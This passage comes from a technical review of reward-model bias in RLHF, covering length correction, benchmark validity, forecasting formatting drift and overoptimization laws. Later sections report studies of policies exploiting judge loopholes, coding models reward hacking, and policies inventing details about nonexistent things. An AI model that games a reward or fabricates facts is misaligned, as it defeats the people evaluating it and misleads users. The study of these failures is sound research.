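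By the measure it was designed for, the curve correction succeeded. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt correlations turned out differently:

| Reward model | Before correction | After curve correction | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
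| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

After the curve correction, all four newer reward models had negative within-prompt correlations, three of them stronger than before. The average size of the within-prompt correlation across all five models rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Even before any correction, the pooled correlation was about three times as large as the within-prompt one, so most of the apparent length bias came from differences between prompts.

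On GSM8K, the error went the other way. The within-prompt correlations for the four newer reward models were close to zero before the curve correction and rose to between +0.074 and +0.146 after it. A plausible reason is that hard maths problems get long solutions with low scores, which makes the pooled trend slope downward. Subtracting that trend then raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones for the same problem.

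The effects on quality were smaller and less consistent. The AlpacaEval win rate compares answers selected with the corrected scores to answers selected with the original ones, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Win rate, curve correction | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
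| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve correction made the selected answers slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two, and no different for one. From a baseline of 62.1%, average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 61.2% with the curve correction and rose to 62.8% with direction removal. Most of the drop came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 3.6 points, and most of the rise came from DeBERTa, which gained 3.6.

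These results are strong evidence that a pooled correlation can fall almost to zero while the within-prompt correlation grows, but much weaker evidence that the within-prompt correlation determines quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the most negative correlation in the table, yet its selected answers improved. Direction removal brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation close to zero but produced the worst win rate. Removing a preference for or against length can also remove useful information if the longer or shorter answers were better.

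The comparison between the two methods also needs some caution because Fein and Lamparth wrote both the direction-removal paper and the re-test. They ran the curve correction only at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues provide a setting to adjust the strength when the assumption about quality fails. They measured correlations and quality but not the average length of the selected answers, so the re-test doesn't show how far length drifted.

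### Equal rankings, different policies

Two reward models can agree on every static pair and still produce different policies. Suppose a policy answers a question in four ways, each a quarter of the time, and two reward models score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bullets | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Correct, plain | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wrong, with bullets | 2.0 | 0.1 |
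| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 |

Both reward models rank the answers in the same order, so they get identical results on any test based on which of two answers scores higher, including the win rates for bold type and lists that Zhang and colleagues measured. Best-of-n sampling also selects the same answers with either model.

Training with a KL penalty produces different policies from the two reward models. At $\beta = 1$, 89% of the optimal policy's answers are correct under both, but 88% have bullets under the first and only 52% under the second. The first reward model gives two points for bullets and the second gives a tenth of a point, although both rank the answers the same way.

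Lamparth and colleagues emphasize a simpler case, in which a correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor. If it halves them, accuracy stays the same, but the policy behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. Features may then drift less only because optimization is weaker, and a developer could mistake this for the removal of a bias. The researchers recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after any correction. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a uniform change of scale. This doesn't cancel the difference between the two reward models in the table, because the relative sizes of the gaps between scores differ from one model to the other.

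*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does test the gaps between scores, using 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets full marks only if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The first reward model in the example would fail this test, because its correct answers are 2 points apart and only 0.1 points separate the worst correct answer from the best wrong one. However, the test catches a preference for bullets only if the equally good answers differ in their use of bullets.

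### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Several groups have checked whether reward models that do well on static benchmarks also produce better policies. They measured the overall quality of the policy's answers, not the drift of single features. A good result therefore shows that a benchmark can be used to find a useful reward model, but not that it can be used to predict a feature such as how many bullets the policy will use.

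There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection. In the main part of *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, on 1,763 prompts of several kinds. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same tendency on code and maths problems. This is unsurprising, because picking the best of four answers is much like picking the best of 16. The 113 reward models also ranged from weak to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

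PPO results are harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model against each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Poor benchmark scores were associated with poor policies, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as the reward model suited the policy.

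A reward model with a high benchmark score could still give poor results in PPO when its starting model or training prompts didn't match the policy's. Some reward models started from Llama Instruct, a relative of the Tulu model with different later training. Several of these were among the best on the benchmark, but PPO against them often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the Llama-based reward models using a smaller KL coefficient and found the same gap in performance.

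The best-of-n samples came from the model that PPO started from, and benchmark scores accurately predicted how well reward models selected among them. The failures under PPO therefore probably come from responses that the policy reaches only later in training, or from the size of the score gaps, which best-of-n ignores, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wen's team trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. They then treated each of the other reward models as the true reward and measured how far the policy fell short of what it could have achieved. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and these outcomes was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under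 PPO, or 0.67 with a moderate KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results. Adding more responses per prompt to the benchmark improved the correlation by only about 0.05.

RewardBench scores can be no help in choosing among strong reward models. Frick and colleagues took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 of Llama's own answers, and they then trained Llama with DPO to prefer the top-scoring answer to another of the 16. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

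The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before this training. Four were slightly below 1178, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' ratings.

This may partly reflect how Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models. All of them already did well on RewardBench, so the differences between their scores were small and could easily be noise. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less for other developers' models than for their own.

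A different static measure did much better. Frick and colleagues calculated how often each reward model agreed with people on 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, and this accuracy correlated at 0.77 with the ratings of the trained policies. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. With only nine reward models, however, the true value behind the 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best one probably looks better than it is.

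Lamparth and colleagues describe two smaller experiments that give weak evidence that static accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. Ivison and colleagues (2024) ran PPO against four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst policy, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best. However, the four policies were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the KL coefficient was not the same for all four. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model further on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but people rated the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained without this change.

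Static accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

The success of the Chatbot Arena measure may be partly due to style. When Frick and colleagues used ratings that adjust for style, the correlation with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while the correlations for their tests of correctness didn't change. The static pairs and the judgments of the trained policies came from users of the same website, who probably had similar tastes in length and formatting. A reward model that shared those tastes would have scored well on the pairs and also trained a policy that the voters liked, so a high correlation here isn't evidence that the reward model is free of bias.

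## Can the drift be forecast before training?

Drift can be forecast to a useful extent if the forecast starts from samples of the policy. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues predicted how the formatting and length of a small language model's outputs would respond to changes in its reward model, and they fixed the predictions before training began. They compared a predictor based on covariance on policy samples with one based on counterfactual prices. Both predicted the directions correctly, but the covariance predictor was much closer on the sizes.

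The experiment starts with a policy already trained with reinforcement learning and changes the reward model. The goal is to predict how the policy's answers after further training will differ from those that continued training on the old reward model would have produced. Developers face this problem whenever they repair a reward model or replace it with a better one.

### Two predictors

Write $\Delta r(x,y)$ for the new reward model's score minus the old one's. Over one small training step, a feature's average changes by roughly the learning rate times its within-prompt covariance with the reward. Switching reward models puts the new reward in place of the old one, so the effect of the switch is the learning rate times the covariance with $\Delta r$. The **covariance predictor** is therefore

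$$\widehat{\Delta f_k} = \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(f_k, \Delta r)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy at the moment of the switch and $\kappa$ converts covariance into drift. In theory, $\kappa$ is about the learning rate times the number of steps early in training, and $1/\beta$ at the KL optimum. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted $\kappa$ to the results instead. What they fixed in advance was the direction and relative size of each change, not its absolute size.

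The **price predictor** begins with each feature's counterfactual price under the old and new reward models, divided by the number of units deleted. This gives a price per header or per list marker. If $\Delta p_j$ is the change in the price of feature $j$, the forecast is

$$\widehat{\Delta f_k} = \kappa \sum_j \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(f_k, f_j)\big]\,\Delta p_j$$

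The covariances between features account for features that occur together. If answers with many headers also tend to have many list markers, a higher reward for headers should increase list markers too.

Both predictors need samples from the policy. The covariance predictor uses the whole change in each response's score, while the price predictor uses only the part of that change revealed by deleting the listed features.

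### When the predictors agree

The two forecasts are identical if the change in reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, $\Delta r = \sum_j \Delta p_j f_j$. Substituting this sum into the first formula gives the second.

An invented example with four answers to one prompt shows both cases. Each of two new reward models increases the reward for a header by 0.05 points.

| Answer | Headers | Words | Change in score, new model 1 | Change in score, new model 2 |
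|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 200 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| D | 4 | 300 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

In model 1, only headers affect the score. Both predictors give 0.2 for headers and 5 for words, before multiplying by $\kappa$. Answers get longer because answers with headers are longer on average.

Model 2 gives answer D another 0.4 points, perhaps because this reward model also favours long answers. Deleting D's headers wouldn't remove these points. The price predictor still gives 0.2 for headers and 5 for words. The covariance predictor now gives 0.4 and 15, because D has many headers and many words, regardless of which feature earned the extra points.

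### Headers and list markers

Real reward models don't simply add up the values of features. In the deletion test by Wang and colleagues, removing headers and bold type lowered the proxy's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing only list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing all three lowered it by 0.485, 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops.

Headers and list markers are therefore substitutes. Subtracting the losses shows that list markers add 0.311 to a plain answer but only 0.028 to one that already has headers. Headers add 0.457 to a plain answer and 0.174 to one that already has list markers.

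Part of this interaction may come from the deletion procedure. Deleting both features at once also joins the lines of a list into one paragraph, which deleting either one alone does not, so some of the extra loss could come from removing the line breaks.

The average reward per unit of a feature is a poor guide to the effect of one more unit. If an answer already has a dozen headers, another one adds less reward than the average implies. The predictor based on per-unit rewards can't represent this, but the covariance predictor uses the scores of whole responses, so it includes such effects automatically.

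### Changing a price through the training labels

To test the predictors, the experimenters needed to change the reward for particular features by known amounts. They took the features from the earlier rent-seeking study, in which Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of answers that the gold reward scored almost equally and the proxy scored very differently. Wang and colleagues then had a judge model describe how the answers in each pair differed. Structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries and lists of external resources appeared mainly in the answers that the proxy overvalued.

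The forecasting study turned these into four features: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and resource lists. Simple rules detect and delete each one without changing other characters. Length was a fifth feature, but the study did not assign it a reward value.

A **soft-label implant** changes how much a reward model rewards a feature. It uses pairs of responses that are identical except that one has the feature. Suppose the original proxy scores a response one point higher with headers than without. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring the version with headers. A new reward model trained with 73% as the label for this pair should learn the same one-point gap. To raise the reward for headers by four points, one trains with the label for a five-point gap, which is over 99%. To lower it by four points, one uses the label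 for a gap of minus three, which is about 5%.

The label for pair $i$ is $\sigma(d_i + \delta)$, where $d_i$ is the proxy's score gap on that pair and $\delta$ is the intended change in the reward for the feature.

Retraining a reward model can change it in unintended ways, so the experiment also included a **placebo**, a reward model trained on the same pairs with the proxy's own preferences as labels. All the reward models shared a base model, random seed and data order. They were trained on the proxy's 3,000 original preference pairs, about 600 deletion pairs for each of the four features, and 600 pairs in which one version lacked a random sentence. The random-deletion pairs were meant to keep the value of ordinary content steady.

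An early version of the placebo had 1,200 of the missing-sentence pairs, and policies trained against it became so wordy within 50 steps that 30% to 42% of responses hit the length limit. With 600 such pairs, responses averaged 489 tokens, compared with 487 under the original proxy. A developer who compared an edited reward model with the untouched original could easily mistake side effects of retraining for effects of the edit.

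The implanted biases were weaker than designed. The intended change was four points, or about 1.9 standard deviations of the proxy's scores. On the policies' own responses, the proxy's reward for headers changed by only 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations, and its reward for list markers by 0.20 to 0.49. The forecasts use these measured changes.

### Eight edited reward models and 54 runs

Setting the reward for each of four features to high or low gives 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues tested a balanced half of them, using a fractional factorial design. The rewards for headers, list markers and summaries took all eight combinations of high and low, and the reward for resource lists was high whenever an odd number of the other three were high. Each reward is therefore high in four of the edited reward models and low in the other four, with the other rewards balanced within each group, so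 all eight models help to estimate the effect of each feature.

The saving means the design can't separate the joint effect of headers and list markers from the joint effect of summaries and resource lists.

The starting policies were six versions of Qwen3-1.7B, each trained for 600 steps against the original proxy. They already formatted heavily, averaging about 16.5 headers and bold elements and 15.5 list markers per response. About 39% of responses ended with a summary, but only 3% had a resource list.

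Each of the six policies first trained for another 50 steps against the placebo. Nine copies of each then continued for 200 steps, one against the placebo and eight against the edited reward models, for a total of 54 runs. The copies of each policy started from the same weights and saw the same prompts in the same order, so the reward model was the only planned difference between them.

Before any of these runs, the experimenters sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models, and recorded both forecasts. They also wrote down how they would analyse the results, including a rule to exclude an edited reward model from the main analysis if more than 10% of responses reached the length limit.

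### Directions and sizes

That rule excluded two edited reward models, both with a higher reward value for summaries and a lower one for headers. The other six gave 24 changes to predict, one for each combination of reward model and feature that had a reward value. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies.

Both predictors got all 20 directions right over steps 160 to 200. Over steps 20 to 30, the covariance predictor got 18 right and the price predictor 17.

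Getting the directions right isn't very impressive. Many of the 20 amount to headers becoming more common after their price went up, which most people would have guessed. The sizes are a harder test. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the explained share,

$$1 - \frac{\sum (\text{observed} - \text{forecast})^2}{\sum \text{observed}^2}$$

with each change in standard deviations of the feature within a prompt. Predicting no change at all scores zero. The main comparison covers the three features that the plan named as primary, with a separate $\kappa$ for each unless the table says otherwise.

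| Comparison | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All three features, steps 160–200 | 82% | 50% |
| Headers and bold type only | 71% | 87% |
| List markers only | 91% | 66% |
| Length only | 84% | 7% |
| All three, one shared κ | 82% | 45% |
| All three, steps 20–30 | 81% | 58% |

The overall difference is well outside sampling error, with 95% intervals of 80% to 88% for the covariance predictor and 46% to 53% for the price predictor. The covariance predictor's whole advantage comes from length. On formatting alone, neither predictor is clearly better. The price predictor did better on headers because, when their price was cut, headers fell two to three times as far as the covariance predictor had forecast.

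The fitted values of $\kappa$ were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, so one number describes the response of all three quite well. All three values are far below the 200 that the KL optimum would give at $\beta = 0.005$. The resource list had a $\kappa$ of only 3.9, perhaps because so few responses contain one.

That exception can reverse which predictor does better. On the four priced features excluding length, the price predictor explains 69% and the covariance predictor 38% when all features share one $\kappa$. With a separate $\kappa$ for each feature, the price predictor explains 75% and the covariance predictor 81%. The shared-$\kappa$ analysis was unplanned, but it is a reason not to apply a coefficient from common features to a rare one.

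The interaction between headers and list markers also appeared early in training. Raising the reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, as one would expect from features that occur together. But raising the reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12 standard deviations. Substitution can explain this fall, since a header adds less to the score of an answer that already has lists. Both effects had faded by step 200.

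### Why length separates the predictors

The price predictor can forecast length only through formatting, since formatted answers tend to be longer. Wang and colleagues point out that when the price of headers rises, long responses with headers may gain more than they would lose if the headers were deleted. $\Delta r$ includes this extra gain but the price does not, as with answer D in the invented example.

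This explanation covers only some of the cases. For each edited reward model, the table gives the measured price changes, the within-prompt spread of its scores compared with the placebo's, and the change in length by the end of training. Price and length changes are in standard deviations.

| Price of headers | Price of list markers | Spread of scores | Observed change in length | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
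|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.28 | 1.39 | +1.28 | +0.62 | −0.47 |
| −0.87 | +0.44 | 1.56 | +1.54 | +1.17 | −0.19 |
| +0.74 | −0.20 | 1.02 | +1.18 | +1.54 | +0.22 |
| +0.67 | −0.22 | 0.97 | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| +0.65 | +0.34 | 1.27 | +2.01 | +1.67 | +0.46 |
| +0.60 | +0.24 | 1.06 | +0.81 | +1.03 | +0.40 |

Responses got longer in every row. In the first row, the rewards for both formatting features fell, so the predictor based on these rewards predicted shorter responses, but length rose by more than a standard deviation.

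The spread of scores is a likely reason. The first edited reward model's scores were 39% more spread out than the placebo's. If a new reward model were exactly the old one times 1.39, $\Delta r$ would be 0.39 times the old reward, and every feature that the old reward encouraged would increase further. A wider spread has this effect under RLOO, which these runs used. The covariance predictor includes this effect, but a change in how much the reward model rewards formatting reveals little about it.

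A second set of runs supports this reading. For three of the six starting policies, Wang and colleagues rescaled the edited reward models so that their scores had the same spread as the placebo's. For the three reward models with the widest original spreads, the extra length fell by about half, from 134 tokens to 68, although part of that drop came from longer responses under the placebo. After rescaling, the covariance predictor explained 66% of the changes and the price predictor 59%, which narrowed the gap between them from 32 points to seven. Much of the price predictor's failure in the main experiment may therefore come from ignoring the scale of the scores, which a developer could measure separately.

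The 84% for length also needs care, because the explained share compares each forecast with a forecast of no change. Length rose under all six reward models, so predicting the same rise of 1.23 standard deviations for each would explain 87% of the averages in the table. The covariance forecasts explain 91%, only slightly more. They partly distinguish the reward models, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and observed length, while the correlation for the price forecasts is about zero. The covariance predictor's main success on length was forecasting a rise in all six cases, including the two where formatting prices implied a fall.

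A longer list of variables would help the price predictor. Some implants had also changed the value of ordinary content, which one can measure by deleting a random sentence. With that change as an additional variable, the share explained by the price predictor rose from 50% to 73%, while the covariance predictor stayed at 82%. But a developer has to know which variable to add, and the covariance predictor doesn't need such a list.

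With all eight reward models included, the covariance predictor explained 83% and the price predictor only 15%, so excluding the two edited models didn't favour the covariance predictor either.

### Replacing the reward model and changing the algorithm

Implanted prices are artificial, and the main experiment fitted $\kappa$ to the same runs it was used to explain. A test with ordinary replacement reward models avoided both weaknesses. From three of the starting policies, training either continued with the original proxy or switched to one of three reward models from the rent-seeking study. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 preference pairs instead of 3,000, and one was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The forecasts used the $\kappa$ values from the factorial runs without refitting.

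The covariance predictor got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the changes. Refitting $\kappa$ would have raised this to 77%, compared with 30% for the price predictor. Formatting and length increased under all three replacements, as forecast. For the Qwen model with 80,000 pairs, the predicted increase was 1.07 standard deviations in length and 0.26 in headers.

Wang and colleagues later ran the other three starting policies as well. Over all six, the explained share was 74%.

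The size of the drift was hardest to forecast for the Llama model. Policies added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted, although the predicted change was small. Despite its name, the Llama case is closer to a change of reward model family than to an improvement, because the two families had similar accuracy. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of about 80% for Llama reward models trained on 20,000 pairs and for Qwen ones trained on 3,000. They had deliberately given Qwen less data to make the families comparable.

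The experimenters also repeated the factorial runs with GRPO on three starting policies. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so the forecast has to do the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left(f_k,\; \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{new}}(x)} - \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{old}}(x)$ are the standard deviations of the new and old reward models' scores across responses to prompt $x$. This version predicted all 22 consistent directions correctly and explained 75% of the changes, compared with 55% for prices. Normalization mattered less than expected from the theory. Without it, the covariance predictor did equally well at step 200 and only slightly worse early on, at 86% instead of 90%.

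### A procedure for comparing reward models

A team that is considering a new reward model can make the same forecast without any training:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the same settings that reinforcement learning will use.
2. Score every response with the current reward model and the candidate, and put both on the scale that training will use.
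3. If the training algorithm is GRPO, divide each score by the standard deviation of that reward model's scores for the same prompt.
4. Subtract the old score from the new one. For each feature of interest, compute its covariance with this difference among the responses to each prompt, then average over prompts.
5. Divide by the feature's own within-prompt standard deviation to compare features with each other.

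A positive result means the feature is forecast to increase, and a negative result means it is forecast to decrease. To forecast how much the feature will change, the team also needs a value of $\kappa$ for each feature, fitted to an earlier change of reward model in the same training setup. Without data from an earlier change, the team can forecast only directions and relative sizes.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues initially sampled responses without chat-prompt formatting, so their estimates of how much the reward model rewards each feature were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high, and they discarded them.

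The procedure takes little compute. It requires sampling 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scoring all 3,200 twice. The 54 factorial runs took about 770 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward model training in the project took under 100.

### How widely the result applies

The evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy model, tiny by current standards, and one small family of proxy reward models. The six starting policies differ only in their random seeds, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other models. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Soubki and colleagues tested the same covariance law independently, but only after the drift had happened.

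The features are also unusually easy to work with. Rules can count headers and delete them cleanly, but they can't do the same for flattery or false confidence. The covariance predictor doesn't need deletion, so in principle it could forecast any property that a judge can rate, but nobody has tested it on a judge-rated property.

Such properties can matter more than formatting. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues asked policies about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, while those trained against a Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30%. The Qwen proxy scored invented details above honest uncertainty even on responses from before reinforcement learning, so the change might have been predictable. But a forecast based on ordinary prompts would probably have missed it, because such prompts rarely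 ask about nonexistent things.

A forecast based on small changes also doesn't cover a policy whose answers run into the length limit, as happened with the two excluded reward models. A developer can't be sure in advance that this won't happen. Both models had the largest dose for summaries, which the experimenters chose because smaller doses failed their validation check.

### Forecasting which loophole a policy exploits

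A similar calculation has worked in a different setting. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with another language model judging whether its answers were correct. These judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of 14 known patterns of this kind the trained model would exploit first.

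Their forecast multiplies how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, a product they call exposure. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a pattern, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs, and the pattern the starting policy produced most often was first in only two. As with formatting, testing the reward source alone gave a worse forecast.

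A refined version of their score is

$$\frac{\hat p\,(a - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of responses with the pattern, $a$ is the judge's acceptance rate for it, and $q_0$ is the acceptance rate for all responses. For a yes/no feature and a yes/no reward, the numerator is exactly their covariance and the denominator is the standard deviation of the reward. The score is therefore the GRPO version of the covariance predictor, except that it uses averages over many prompts instead of working within each one. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

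The formula also helps explain why all the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Training reinforces an empty answer only if the judge accepts it at a higher rate than the average response. Judges with these flaws accepted 61% to 67% of ordinary responses on easy problems but only 19% to 23% on hard ones, so an empty answer could exceed the average rate much more easily on hard problems.

The unmodified policy produced only 19 responses out of 174,760 that fitted any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of the patterns to its earlier fine-tuning data, replacing about a quarter of that data in the main runs. In six further runs with only 3% to 3.8% replaced, exposure again identified the first exploited pattern every time. The results are good evidence about which of several available loopholes a policy will exploit first, but weaker evidence about whether a loophole will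 appear at all.

### Simulating a run or combining earlier ones

Two other methods use past training runs instead of a formula for the next step. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when a coding model will start reward hacking, which means collecting the reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper defines the start as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit such a flaw.

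The simulator tracks three probabilities for each prompt: a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. It repeatedly draws simulated answers, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from earlier runs. Under these rules, a hack that earns reward on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. This effect is why the models in the hint experiment copied hints that were always wrong. The covariance formula leaves it out when applied to each prompt separately.

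Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecast of the median step at which hacking starts was off by 11.3%. A forecast from five real runs of each setup was off by 23.5%, because the starting step varies a lot from run to run. The initial rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict the starting step, because policies that hacked more at first sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point.

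The simulator and the covariance predictor make different kinds of predictions. The simulator predicts the effect of changing the model size, learning rate or prompt order while the reward and prompts stay the same, so it can't predict the effect of a new reward model. It also needs records of runs in which the behaviour has already appeared.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do forecast the effect of a new reward, by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Their method starts from the exponential tilt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones with weights $\alpha_k$, and every policy is optimal for its own reward, then the new optimum satisfies

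$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_k \alpha_k \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. A regression on a small set of scored responses gives the weights. The result is a working policy that a developer can sample from, so any feature can be measured without deciding on a list beforehand.

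On maths problems with a reward for both correctness and length, the combined policy came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The closest single policy could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

For rewards that aren't sums of the old ones, Hamidieh and colleagues first check how much of the new reward's variation the existing policies can explain. Of the 23 forecasts that passed this check, three failed badly, recovering less than half of the reward gain and ending no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Of the 27 that didn't pass, 15 failed.

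In the maths test, length was part of the reward, so the result doesn't show that the method can forecast a side effect. Hamidieh and colleagues say they haven't tested unintended effects and warn that a new reward may lead to exploits too rare to appear in the responses they use for fitting. The covariance predictor has the same weakness with features that never appear in its samples.

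## How long does a forecast hold as training continues?

In the forecasting study by Wang and colleagues, predictions of formatting and length were still accurate after 200 training steps. Predictions of quality from the same samples were accurate for about 30 steps, but by step 200 the edited reward models ranked in nearly the opposite order to the one predicted.

Any forecast from a single checkpoint should get worse with time, because the covariance it uses changes as the policy moves. For the KL optimum at strength $t = 1/\beta$, the average of a feature on one prompt is

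$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] + t\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r) + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)(r-\bar r)^2\big] + \dots$$

with every term on the right computed under the reference policy. A first-order forecast stops after the covariance. Doubling the strength of optimization doubles the predicted drift but quadruples the first term that the forecast leaves out.

### Overoptimization curves

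Researchers first measured this kind of decay in the reward itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because human labels were too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy.

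Gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The original paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. Gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ under best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so policies could move further before gold reward fell.

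Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-n using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, but it also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The covariance lemma applies to gold reward because gold reward, like length, is a property of a response. Along the path of KL optima, gold reward therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with proxy reward under the current policy. It rises while responses with higher proxy reward tend to have higher gold reward, and peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

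Gao and colleagues suggest why the covariance might fall. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths where writing more no longer improves the answer. They expected this to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward but didn't test it separately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits win rates for methods that train no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so these results don't favour the RL formula's logarithm.

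*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data as a variable. In its theoretical model, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, increasing it further does not raise this maximum. More data raises it slowly. In the simplest version of the model, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

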